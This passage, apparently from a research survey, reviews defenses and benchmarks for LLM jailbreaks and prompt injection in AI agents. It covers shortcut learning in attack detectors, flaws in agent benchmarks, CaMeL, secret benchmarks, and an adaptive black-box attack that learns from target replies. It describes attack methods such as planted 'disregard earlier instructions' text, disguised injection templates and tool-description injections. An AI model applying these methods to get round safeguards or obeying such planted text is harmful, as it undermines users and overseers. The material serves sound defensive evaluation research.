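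The main drawback of these defenses was that models refused harmless requests. Models trained with circuit breakers refused more than half of them, which makes their low attack success rates less impressive. X-Boundary uses the same basic method but also trains the model to separate its internal representations of refusals from those of borderline harmless answers. This cut needless refusals to 28.7%, still twice the original rate. The defenses mostly preserved general ability, although training on examples of refusals lowered the programming score by about five points. These figures do not show whether training on conversations weakens protection against single-turn jailbreaks, which a developer would need to test separately.

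The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) found that defenses aimed specifically at multi-turn jailbreaks were scarce and that stronger ones often made models less useful. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes several newer defenses, including training against an attacker that keeps improving and a system of cooperating agents that detects and misleads attackers. It argues that these defenses can still miss danger building up mid-conversation, or respond so broadly that they make models less helpful.

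In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) report a better balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason about how a conversation develops, using about 4,000 attacks from five attack programs, 2,400 ordinary dialogues and 600 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects. Across seven multi-turn benchmarks, the average ASR was 14.5%, compared with 31.4% for the best competing defense and 74.9% for the undefended model. The trained model still answered 93.3% of harmless requests in tests of excessive refusal. However, the average ASR does not separate attacks like those in the training data from unfamiliar ones.

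Known attacks shape these newer defenses much as GCG shaped R2D2. The *X-Teaming* training data, for example, consist of conversations in which the X-Teaming attack succeeded, with the harmful final answer replaced by a refusal. Training on such data may be a reasonable response to a newly discovered threat, but it could also produce defenses tuned to the patterns of a few attack programs.

Tests with prepared conversations are unlikely to expose this problem. Song and colleagues found that X-Boundary cut MultiBreak's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 62.1% to 18.1%, but the scripts could not adapt to the defense. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which trains a model to decide whether a conversation is harmful before answering, also used scripted attacks and leaves adaptive attackers as an open problem.

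## Do filters recognize attacks or the benchmarks' examples of them?

A filter trained on examples can learn to tell their sources apart instead of learning to recognize attacks. Suppose all its harmless examples are office emails and all its attacks come from one jailbreak forum. It could score almost perfectly by learning what office emails look like, but it would then let through an attack written as an office email. Testing it on more examples from the same two sources would not expose the mistake.

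Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this problem inflates the scores of attack detectors. Fomin pooled 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The datasets include AdvBench, HarmBench and the agent benchmark InjecAgent, along with ordinary emails and questions. For testing, Fomin merged two datasets of attempts to extract a password, which left 17. Six contain only malicious text and five contain only harmless text, so a detector could classify every sample in those 11 correctly just by recognizing which dataset it came from.

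### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin's main detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. Researchers usually test such detectors by cross-validation. They shuffle all the samples, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until they have tested on every part. Samples from every dataset therefore end up in both training and testing.

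Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) prevents this:

$$\mathrm{LODO}_i=\mathrm{Metric}\big(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\,D_i\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the whole collection of datasets and $D_i$ is one of them. The classifier $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ trains on every dataset except $D_i$ and is then scored on $D_i$ with a metric such as accuracy. The procedure repeats for every dataset.

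Fomin summarizes the results with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. With Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model, AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 under LODO. Across four models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

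Some individual datasets show larger gaps. The table gives the detector's accuracy on six datasets that come with their own test samples. (The two columns use different numbers of samples, so the gaps are approximate.)

| Dataset | Other samples from it used in training | Whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav, attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap, attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
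| Qualifire, attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron, ordinary office emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset, attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard, attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Results on new datasets were also hard to predict. The detector flagged 90.8% of AdvBench's harmful requests but only 42.8% of HarmBench's. The version that used Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, while the version that used a small Qwen model's caught none, although both had scored nearly perfectly in cross-validation.

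Fomin works for Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents and could benefit if customers lose faith in published test scores. But the study's main result counts against detectors that Fomin built, and the datasets and code are public.

### Signs of the dataset inside the detector

To test whether a detector could recognize its data sources, Fomin trained another classifier to identify the dataset each sample came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 14% for always choosing the largest dataset. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many signals, few of which are active at once.

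That shows only that the information is available, so Fomin also looked for features whose usefulness depends on a particular dataset. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the full detector and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is:

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A retention near 1 means that the feature matters about as much whichever dataset is left out, while a retention near 0 means that leaving out some dataset makes it almost useless. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin calls these shortcuts. The share of features that count as shortcuts rises from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

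But the shortcuts may not explain the gap. Deleting all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated, and Fomin does not claim the shortcuts cause the gap. In another experiment, Fomin removed the 16 patterns of activity that best identified the datasets. Detection of attacks from LLMail-Inject rose by 21.4 points, but detection of attacks from InjecAgent fell by 34.4, and overall accuracy dropped slightly. The signals that identify a dataset apparently overlap with those that identify an attack, so a developer can't simply delete the dataset signals. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried closed the gap, and the best added 0.7 points.

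When Fomin left out the password attacks, the detector lost its only dataset devoted to that kind of attack. It may have done worse partly because the attack was new to it, even if it had never relied on the dataset's style.

### Leaving out a whole attack family

An experiment in an appendix to Fomin's paper helps separate these explanations by leaving entire categories out of training. If a detector learns what prompt injections have in common, training on two datasets of injections should help it with a third, and removing all three should lower its accuracy much more than removing one. The table shows accuracy on each category.

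| Category | One dataset left out at a time | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless text | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The related dataset helped a great deal with harmful requests but made almost no difference for jailbreaks and prompt injections. Detection of LLMail-Inject even improved by 9.9 points when the other injection datasets were left out of training. The detector seems to have learned little about prompt injection that it could apply to a new set of examples.

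The comparison has weaknesses. The paper elsewhere reports prompt injection detection of 66.7% or 68% with one dataset left out, so the true loss from removing the whole family may be closer to six points than one. Several mixed datasets that contain jailbreaks also apparently stayed in training, so the jailbreak family may not have been fully removed.

Detection rates also varied widely within each family. Among the prompt injections, the detector caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks but 63.1% of those in BIPIA, a benchmark with instructions planted in emails, tables and code. A single detection rate for "prompt injection" therefore depends heavily on which benchmark the injections came from.

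In *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2025) guarded against memorized attacks by dividing BIPIA's 30 types of text attack and 20 types of code attack equally between training and testing. A model they trained on one half resisted nearly all the attacks in the other. But both halves use the same five applications and the same way of inserting instructions. Fomin's results suggest that a defense could pass such a test and still do badly on injections from another source.

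*PromptSleuth* (2025) reports a similar drop among existing defenses. On an easy set, whose attacks resemble those in earlier datasets, most of the defenses did about as well as in earlier tests. On a harder set, the template-based defenses flagged every harmless prompt and missed 88% to 99% of the attacks. Reversing their answers would make them more accurate, so something peculiar to the harder set may make attacks look harmless and harmless prompts look like attacks.

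None of these tests involves an attacker who studies the detector, even though adaptive attacks broke most of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on disguised and unfamiliar injections, but it also uses six fixed attack strategies and gives the attacker no feedback. A detector that fails these tests is unreliable even against people who don't try to evade it.

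### Retraining a detector as attacks change

A developer who can't collect every family of attacks in advance could retrain the detector as new attacks appear. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested this approach on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, ordered by date from February to December 2023.

The share of jailbreaks missed by a detector trained on the first month rose gradually from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The researchers then retrained it every week, using its own decisions about which prompts were jailbreaks as the labels. With false alarms limited to 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged one, and having people label every new sample could do no better.

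This worked because each week's jailbreaks looked much like those of the week before. The data may exaggerate that similarity, since about 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates. Piet and colleagues combined the templates with different harmful requests and used votes on a jailbreak-sharing website to estimate how popular each template was on a given day. The method also caught fewer jailbreaks when the first detector trained on one week of data instead of a month. With false alarms limited to 0.3%, the version retrained on its own labels then caught 97.3% of jailbreaks instead of 99.8%.

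The collection contains only hand-written jailbreaks that fit in one message and work with many different requests. To see how the retrained detector would handle a new family of attacks, the researchers tested it on AutoDAN and GCG. It caught 10% of the AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the GCG prompts that produced harmful answers. Retraining the detector on its own labels wouldn't help much, because it would label most of the new attacks as harmless.

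Their alternative, active monitoring, looks at what a prompt does to a model:

1. The monitor selects prompts that have produced a harmful answer.
2. A language model separates the user's request from the text around it.
3. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests into that text and runs each one.
4. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, it classifies the text as a jailbreak.

The monitor caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts without having seen either family. It caught 95.9% of the successful familiar jailbreaks, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Because it acts only after the model has given a harmful answer, it is more useful for discovering new attacks than for blocking them.

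Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts could add what the monitor finds to the detector's training data. A monitor like this could also supply the first examples that *Rapid Response* needs.

### What three agent benchmarks include

Filters for AI agents raise the same problem, and the standard benchmarks for agents word their attacks in very few ways. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. About half of the attacker instructions cause direct harm, such as sending money or unlocking a door, and the rest steal private data. An "enhanced" version of each case adds the same sentence telling the agent to disregard its earlier instructions. The benchmark supplies the tool's response containing the planted text, so the agent doesn't have to plan anything before the attack.

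AgentDojo is more realistic. The agent chooses its own tools and changes the state of a simulated inbox, bank account or calendar, and code then checks whether the user or the attacker got what they wanted. The first version, described in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), had 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. The paper compared four fixed wordings for the planted instruction and found large differences in their success. Choosing the best wording for each case raised the ASR by another ten points. The paper warned that a static set of attacks would be of limited use, and AgentDojo is designed to let others add adaptive ones.

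*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers more routes into an agent, with attacks through the user's prompt, tool responses, the agent's memory and its system prompt. It includes ten scenarios and more than 400 tools. But its ten basic injection attacks use only five wordings, each tried in the user's prompt and in a tool response, and one of the five combines the other four. The benchmark would therefore look much broader in a taxonomy based on points of entry than in one based on wording.

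### A simple filter with a perfect score

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a simple filter could beat these benchmarks. Their filter, the Sanitizer, is a language model that receives the user's request and each tool's output. It rewrites the output to remove anything that looks like a planted instruction, then passes it to the agent. They used the same prompt for the filter on every benchmark. The table shows results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

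| Defense | ASR | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.69% | 83.02% | 50.01% |
| Detector that stops the agent | 7.95% | 41.49% | 21.14% |
| Tool filter | 6.84% | 73.13% | 56.28% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 74.09% | 69.15% |
| CaMeL (published figures) | 0% | 53.60% | 54.50% |

The Sanitizer also cut the ASR on InjecAgent from 8.3% to 0.3%. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 68.75% to 16.33%, which doesn't support the paper's claim of perfect security on every benchmark tested. Bhagwatkar and colleagues explain that some of the attacker's tools in that benchmark are harmless, so the filter doesn't remove the instructions to use them.

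InjecAgent also shows how quickly a fixed attack can become outdated. In the original study, adding its extra sentence to the attacks roughly doubled their success rate on GPT-4, from 24% to 47%. On GPT-4o, attacks with the sentence succeeded less often than attacks without it (3.8% against 8.3%), probably because the sentence made them more obvious.

### Flaws in the agent benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found faults in the benchmarks themselves. In some AgentDojo cases, the planted text replaced information the agent needed, such as the items and amounts on a bill it had to pay. The agent would fail the user's task even if it ignored the attack. Some checks were also too strict. One required the recipient's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the right message and an extra one failed. After the researchers corrected such cases, GPT-4o without defenses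 completed 72.19% of tasks under attack, up from 60.87%.

Agent Security Bench had a more serious fault. It counted an attack as successful if the agent called the attacker's tool, but it added that tool to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen it. When the agent could choose from all the tools, including the attacker's, the attack success rate fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. An agent could also get a perfect score for usefulness by calling every ordinary tool, even if it did nothing sensible with the results.

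AgentDojo made agents under attack look less useful than they were, and Agent Security Bench exaggerated the danger. InjecAgent doesn't measure usefulness at all, so a defense that stopped the agent from doing anything would appear ideal.

### A stronger attack in three stages

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested the Sanitizer harder by attacking it in three stages, using only AgentDojo's Slack tasks. They began with an attack already in AgentDojo. If that failed, they tried seven fixed templates that disguise the planted instruction as ordinary, trustworthy information about the data. If those failed too, they gave a language model information about how the defense worked and had it use feedback to revise the attack over ten rounds.

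| Defense | Existing attack | Added by disguised templates | Added by adaptive attacker | Total ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8% | 64% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30% |

PromptArmor, which also uses a language model to find and remove injections, had a published ASR of 0.47% on AgentDojo, almost the same as the Sanitizer's. Under the stronger attacks, its ASR was more than twice as high. The original benchmark was so easy that it could not distinguish a fairly good filter from a poor one.

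The disguised templates accounted for most of PromptArmor's failures and a good part of the Sanitizer's. They were a fixed list, so a better static benchmark could have included them. The Sanitizer's remaining failures appeared only when an attacker could learn from its responses.

### CaMeL's different approach

Some researchers doubt that recognizing attacks is a sound basis for security. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) argues that detectors need an extremely low false-alarm rate and regular retraining to keep up with new attacks. It proposes limiting what untrusted text can do, as CaMeL does.

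CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One plans the actions from the user's request, and the other reads untrusted material but cannot use tools. Ordinary program code carries out the plan and checks each action against rules written for the application. If a user asks for a summary of recent emails, for example, the plan contains no step for sending money, and an instruction hidden in an email can't add one, even if it goes undetected.

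Without attacks, CaMeL completed 53.60% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 83.02% for undefended GPT-4o, and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens. Some of the 29-point gap may come from differences in setup, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results and used its published figures instead. Under attack, CaMeL completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent, which the planted instructions often diverted.

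### Two zeros with different meanings

CaMeL and the Sanitizer both have an ASR of 0% on AgentDojo, but these zeros do not support equally broad conclusions. AgentDojo's Slack setting has 105 attack cases. If each attack had an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that all 105 would fail is $(1-p)^{105}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

$$(1-p)^{105}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 2.8\%$$

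We can therefore be fairly confident that the Sanitizer's true failure rate was below 2.8%, but only for attacks like those in the test. The three-stage attack succeeded 30% of the time on the same tasks. Testing thousands more cases with the original wording would have lowered the 2.8% limit but not made it more relevant to disguised attacks.

The main evidence for CaMeL's security is its design. If the rules are right and the code works, no wording can add a forbidden action. A benchmark can reveal mistakes in the rules or the code, but the argument doesn't depend on having tested every kind of wording.

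Static tests can reveal many of the design's own limits. Debenedetti and colleagues found one in the tool filter, a simpler restriction in which the agent chooses the tools it needs before reading any untrusted data. The filter worked well on AgentDojo because many user tasks only require reading, while the attacker needs to send or change something. But in 17% of the cases, the user's task required every tool that the attacker needed, so the filter could not help. The filter would score worse on a benchmark with more such cases.

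Debenedetti and colleagues also warn that stronger forms of isolation may not stop an attack that only changes information, such as a hotel listing that gets the agent to recommend that hotel. The agent takes no forbidden action, but the user still gets bad advice. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' AgentDojo figures therefore can't show whether CaMeL or the Sanitizer would handle such attacks better. *The Devil is in the Context* tested CaMeL on 40 attacks that changed only content, and one succeeded.

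Where an instruction enters can matter as much as its wording. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo's tasks, putting the same planted text either in a tool's output or in the description that tells the agent what the tool does. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through outputs and 74.6% through descriptions, while on GPT-4.1 the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. In rankings by attack success rate, 35 of the 78 pairs of models (44.9%) changed order between outputs and descriptions, close to the half expected if the two rankings were unrelated. For most models, though, testing only outputs missed little of the danger, with a median underestimate of 1.4 percentage points.

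Defenses that repeat the user's request or mark untrusted text worked much better against instructions planted in tool outputs than against those planted in tool descriptions. The Sanitizer reads only outputs, so an instruction planted in a description would presumably bypass it. A defense like CaMeL might also be vulnerable if its planner trusts the descriptions. Sakib and colleagues found that a tool filter that reads the descriptions protected well against both kinds of attack.

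A static benchmark can also test whether a restriction blocks legitimate work. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that help run computer networks, using three small models and 240 attacks. Some attacks included false claims that a manager had approved a dangerous change. The benchmark also has ten cases in which a change really was approved.

| Defense | Unsafe actions under attack |
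|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Marking untrusted text | 18.33% |
| A second model as judge | 10% |
| Blocking the change tool entirely | 5% |
| Checking the official approval record | 0% |

Blocking the tool looked fairly safe, but it prevented every approved change. The defense that checked the approval record allowed all of them. Its perfect score depends on attackers being unable to alter that record, and the same researchers designed the defense and the benchmark. Still, the attack cases alone would not show this difference between the two defenses.

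CaMeL has the same kind of problem with tasks that it can't plan in advance. *AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark similar to AgentDojo, but its tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL's ASR on AgentDyn was zero with every model tested, but it also completed none of the user tasks. CaMeL needs detailed rules for each application, and better rules might have let it complete some of the tasks.

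## Can a benchmark be built that defenses cannot be fitted to?

Developers can fit a defense to a benchmark by training on its prompts, tuning the defense to patterns typical of the programs that generated them, filtering answers with the benchmark's own judge, or teaching a model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Researchers have proposed four remedies. Each makes some kinds of fitting harder, but none prevents them all.

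| Remedy | What it makes harder | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the attacks secret | Training on the exact prompts or tuning to the judge | Outsiders can't repeat the test |
| Keep renewing the attacks | Relying on protection against old attacks | Scores from different editions are hard to compare |
| Run a standard adaptive attack | Stopping only attacks prepared in advance | More computing, and access that companies may refuse |
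| Report worst cases, held-out families and harmless prompts | Hiding a weakness behind an average, or refusing too much | More testing, and no single score |

### A secret choice from a public taxonomy

In February 2026, MLCommons released a taxonomy of single-message jailbreaks, with four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms. It used the taxonomy to choose 12 attacks for its Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, which followed in October. The taxonomy is public, but MLCommons does not reveal which attacks it chose, so a developer who wants a good score has to prepare for the whole taxonomy.

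The selection of attacks is secret, but the techniques are not, since all 12 attacks came from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions. A developer could train on everything in the literature and do well. That training would protect the model against those attacks, but a good score would not show how it handles multi-turn conversations, images or planted instructions, which v1.0 leaves out.

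Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten by the attacks. They dropped one attack from the results because the judge could not handle it. The published figures therefore cover 11 attacks and only seven of the eight categories. The main measure is the Resilience Gap:

$$\mathrm{RG}=\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}}-\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

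NVR, the non-violating rate, is the share of answers that break none of the benchmark's safety rules. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, the 7.57-point gap mentioned earlier.

A system with a small gap can still be unsafe, because a system that already answers many harmful requests has fewer refusals for an attack to overturn. Under attack, the systems' rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% on requests about violent crime and fell from 20.31% to 17.67% on requests for sexual content. The two gaps are very different, but the rates under attack are about the same.

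### Systems that did better under attack

Three of the five large systems (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. This was new for MLCommons. In the first version of its benchmark, from 2025, all 39 models scored worse under attack than on plain requests. The three smaller systems in v1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points between the two conditions, so the overall figure combines two very different groups.

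Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations. A model may fail to understand a rewritten request and give a harmless answer by accident, or the judge may fail to understand a disguised answer. The model may also recognize the form of a jailbreak and refuse because of it. Other possible explanations are real robustness and the settings used to generate the answers. The results don't show which of these explanations are correct.

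How the researchers chose the requests may also have contributed. They kept only requests that at least two of 12 systems had answered unsafely in plain form. This raised the baseline rate of unsafe answers and left more room for an attack to lower it.

Refusal based on form is the explanation that matters most for fitting. A model trained to refuse anything written like a known jailbreak could do well whichever attacks MLCommons had picked, as long as they resembled familiar ones, so keeping the attacks secret does not prevent this kind of fitting.

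Errors by the automated judge make the gaps even harder to interpret. On a sample of 859 answers labeled by people, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Nine people labeled the first 40 answers, but only one person labeled each of the others.

Those error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe answers would flag at least that share of all answers, even if all were safe, but this judge flagged only 18.65% under attack. It must have flagged a smaller share of safe answers on the benchmark than in the labeled sample, but nobody knows how much smaller. Its error rates may also differ between plain and disguised requests, which could account for part of the 7.57-point gap.

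### How secrecy trades against checking

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, tried to measure how well benchmarks guard against becoming misleading. Their system, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 precautions against them. Each failure has a severity and a likelihood. The likelihood starts at 1 and falls with each precaution taken.

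For example, the researchers give a severity of 0.8 to the risk that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, so a benchmark that does this earns

$$0.8\times 1-0.8\times(1-0.7)=0.56$$

points. The researchers add up such points and convert the total to a scale from 0 to 100. One of their five scores, longevity, covers failures that develop over time, such as developers training on the test.

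AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, scored 75 for longevity, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, scored 52. None of the other 24 benchmarks scored above 28, and 20 of them scored 11 or less. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to academic norms, because conferences encourage researchers to publish their data so that others can repeat the work.

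These scores measure precautions, not how long benchmarks lasted. Keeping the test private counts as a precaution, so a private benchmark scores well partly by definition. The researchers compared longevity scores with how quickly models had improved on seven benchmarks. ARC-AGI-Private did last longest, but they say the sample is far too small to draw conclusions. Five reviewers who independently scored one benchmark agreed only moderately.

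BenchRisk also has a conflict of interest. At least one of its researchers helped create AILuminate, and several worked on the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, which cites BenchRisk to support its own secrecy. HarmBench and JailbreakBench are not among the 26 benchmarks.

The case for a private judge doesn't depend on these scores, because a developer who has the judge can use it to filter a model's answers. Kim and colleagues did this and reduced the toxicity measured by DecodingTrust to zero.

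Keeping a benchmark private prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could correct AgentDojo's faulty test cases because the code was public. MLCommons keeps its prompts, answers and labels for authorized auditors, and by October one member organization had reviewed the attack code. Maple and colleagues found and disclosed one error themselves, which an outside reader could not have noticed. They had meant to exclude any model that helped create the attacks, but a small Qwen model that had generated prompts for one attack was among the systems tested.

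Secrecy also limits which systems researchers can test. Running a secret prompt on a company's hosted model may reveal the prompt to the company, which is one reason v1.0 covers only open-weight systems and omits the most widely used commercial models. The plain requests in v1.0 came from a public practice set of about 12,000, so a developer could already have trained on them. MLCommons plans to use its private set in later versions.

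McGregor and colleagues want some benchmarks to stay public. A researcher comparing training methods needs to see which prompts failed, while a company choosing a model needs a score that the seller hasn't trained for. Publishing one set of attacks for research and keeping another private for purchasing decisions would serve both, although someone would have to pay to maintain the private set.

### Turning new papers into tests

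A fixed set of attacks also goes out of date, even if it is secret. To add a new attack, an engineer usually has to read the paper, write working code and check it against the published results, which can take weeks or months. *Jailbreak Foundry* gives this work to AI agents. One turns the paper into a plan, another writes the code, and a third compares the two line by line and requests corrections.

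The software then runs the attack under the paper's original conditions. If the attack's success rate is more than ten points below the published figure, another agent looks for the cause and attempts one repair.

The researchers rebuilt 30 attacks this way, taking an average of 28.2 minutes for each. The rebuilt attacks' success rates averaged 0.26 points higher than the published ones, but this average overstates the method's accuracy because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The individual differences ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high, and their average size was 5.7 points.

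The researchers rebuilt five attacks both with and without the original code. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% from the papers alone, compared with the 77% average the papers had reported. For one attack, having the code raised the success rate by 48.6 points. If the inventors of an attack keep their code private, a benchmark may therefore include a weak copy of the attack and make defenses look better than they are.

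The collection includes five multi-turn attacks but none that use images or need a model's gradients, as GCG does. The researchers also considered only papers that reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench. Updates to the collection would never add an attack that fits neither benchmark, so an updated benchmark can still miss the same attacks as older ones.

The slides for *Jailbreak Foundry* describe a public leaderboard where others can submit attacks. This makes attacks easier to test but also to misuse. A paper or its code could also contain planted instructions aimed at the agents reading it. The researchers say future versions need stronger protection against this.

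### Regenerating the prompts

A benchmark can be renewed with less effort by keeping the same attacks and replacing the prompts. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) introduces one way to do this, called JBDistill. The researchers ran existing attacks on four small open models, using 200 requests from HarmBench, and kept the 500 prompts that worked on the most models. These prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on ten other models, compared with 53.1% for prompts picked at random from the same pool. Everyone tests with the same prompts, so the results are comparable, and anyone can rerun the process to get a fresh set.

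To see whether a new edition would rank models in the same way, Zhang and colleagues generated one with no prompts from the original. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Ten models form 45 pairs, and four pairs changed order:

$$\tau=1-\frac{2\times 4}{45}\approx 0.822$$

The rankings were fairly stable, so scores from two editions should be roughly comparable. But the stability may also mean that both editions test much the same thing. They come from the same attack programs and harmful requests, so a defense that had learned the style of those programs' output might pass every edition. A direct test would be to train a model on one edition and see how much of its improvement disappears on the next.

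The selection rule also has a drawback, because prompts that break nearly every model are poor at distinguishing between models. With the most effective prompts, Zhang and colleagues could confidently separate 71.1% of model pairs. A rule that spread the prompts more evenly over the requests raised this to 84.4% but lowered the success rate to 73.3%.

### A standard attack that learns from its target

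Renewed prompts are still static attacks. Image researchers have AutoAttack, which anyone can run unchanged on a new model. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues want an equivalent for jailbreaks (*Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need*, 2026). Their attack trains an attacker model on the target's replies. It needs no access to the target's internals, so it can also run against a model with filters around it.

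A later version of the paper, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), describes the attack as "adapting" instead of "adaptive". The attack adjusts itself to each target without anyone studying the defense and designing an attack for it, as Nasr and colleagues did. It therefore takes fewer resources and less effort to repeat, but is probably weaker than an attack designed by a determined expert.

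The researchers trained the attacker on 60 requests from JailbreakBench and tested it on the other 40. Each attack had up to 512 attempts per request. The table shows the share of the 40 requests for which at least one attempt worked, according to StrongREJECT's automated judge.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Best of six earlier attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60% | 40% | 72% | 80% |
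| With Circuit Breakers | 0% | 12% | 25% | 72% |
| With Circuit Breakers and a filter | Cannot be used | 0% | 20% | 57% |
| With LAT | 10% | 12% | 38% | 45% |
| With continuous adversarial training | 0% | 17% | 45% | 53% |

Someone who tested Circuit Breakers with only GCG and PAIR would have thought it an excellent defense. Testing with JBDistill's prompts would have led to the same conclusion, since they succeeded only 7% of the time against a circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B, which ranked as the safest model. But the 7% is the success rate of single prompts, while the new attack could make hundreds of attempts.

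The researchers also attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model whose operator adds its own filter. The new attack succeeded on 85% of requests within 128 attempts, compared with 27.5% for the better of two earlier attacks. A version trained on Qwen 2.5 32B and not on GLM reached 92.5%.

Because the attacker learns from an automated judge, it may learn to produce answers that only look harmful. One of the researchers therefore labeled a sample of the supposed successes without knowing which attack had produced them. Automated judging had overstated some success rates by up to 213%. The team then estimated a corrected rate:

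$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{z=1}^{B}\Big[1-(1-\hat{p})^{K_z}\Big]$$

$B$ is the number of requests, $K_z$ is the number of answers to request $z$ that the judge flagged, and $\hat{p}$ is the share of flagged answers that the human reader confirmed. If the reader confirmed half of the flagged answers and the judge flagged three answers to a request, the chance that at least one of the three was truly harmful would be $1-0.5^3$, or 87.5%.

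This correction lowered the new attack's success rate, especially against Circuit Breakers, but the attack still succeeded much more often than the others. The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, but a judge that misclassifies one answer will probably misclassify similar answers to the same request, so the corrected rates may still be too high.

### Could the standard attack become a target?

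The researchers plan to release the code and trained attackers. A developer could use them to generate thousands of prompts and train a model to refuse those prompts. Testing that model with the released attackers would then be another static test. Retraining the attacker against the new model would be a better test, and anyone who reports a result should say which test they used.

Retraining doesn't remove the problem entirely. The attack sends a single short message, so a defense could improve against it and still fail against long stories or conversations. A defense that refuses almost everything at first might also look stronger than it is, because it gives the attacker little to learn from. The researchers suspect this is why the attack trained on GLM did worse against GLM than the one trained on Qwen, which gave harmful answers more often early in training. (The difference is only three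 requests if they used the same 40.) RobustBench had a similar problem with defenses that disrupted gradients, and it excluded them.

An attack also can't become a standard test for the leading commercial systems unless their developers allow outsiders to run it. OpenAI suspended the researchers' account during early experiments, although they had a grant for red teaming, and the researchers decided not to attack Anthropic's models for similar reasons.

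*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a FAR.AI leaderboard that estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. Blocking one listed attack would not improve a model's score if another worked at the same price. The estimate still depends on which attacks the testers know, and would go out of date when somebody found a cheaper one.

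### Worst cases and held-out families

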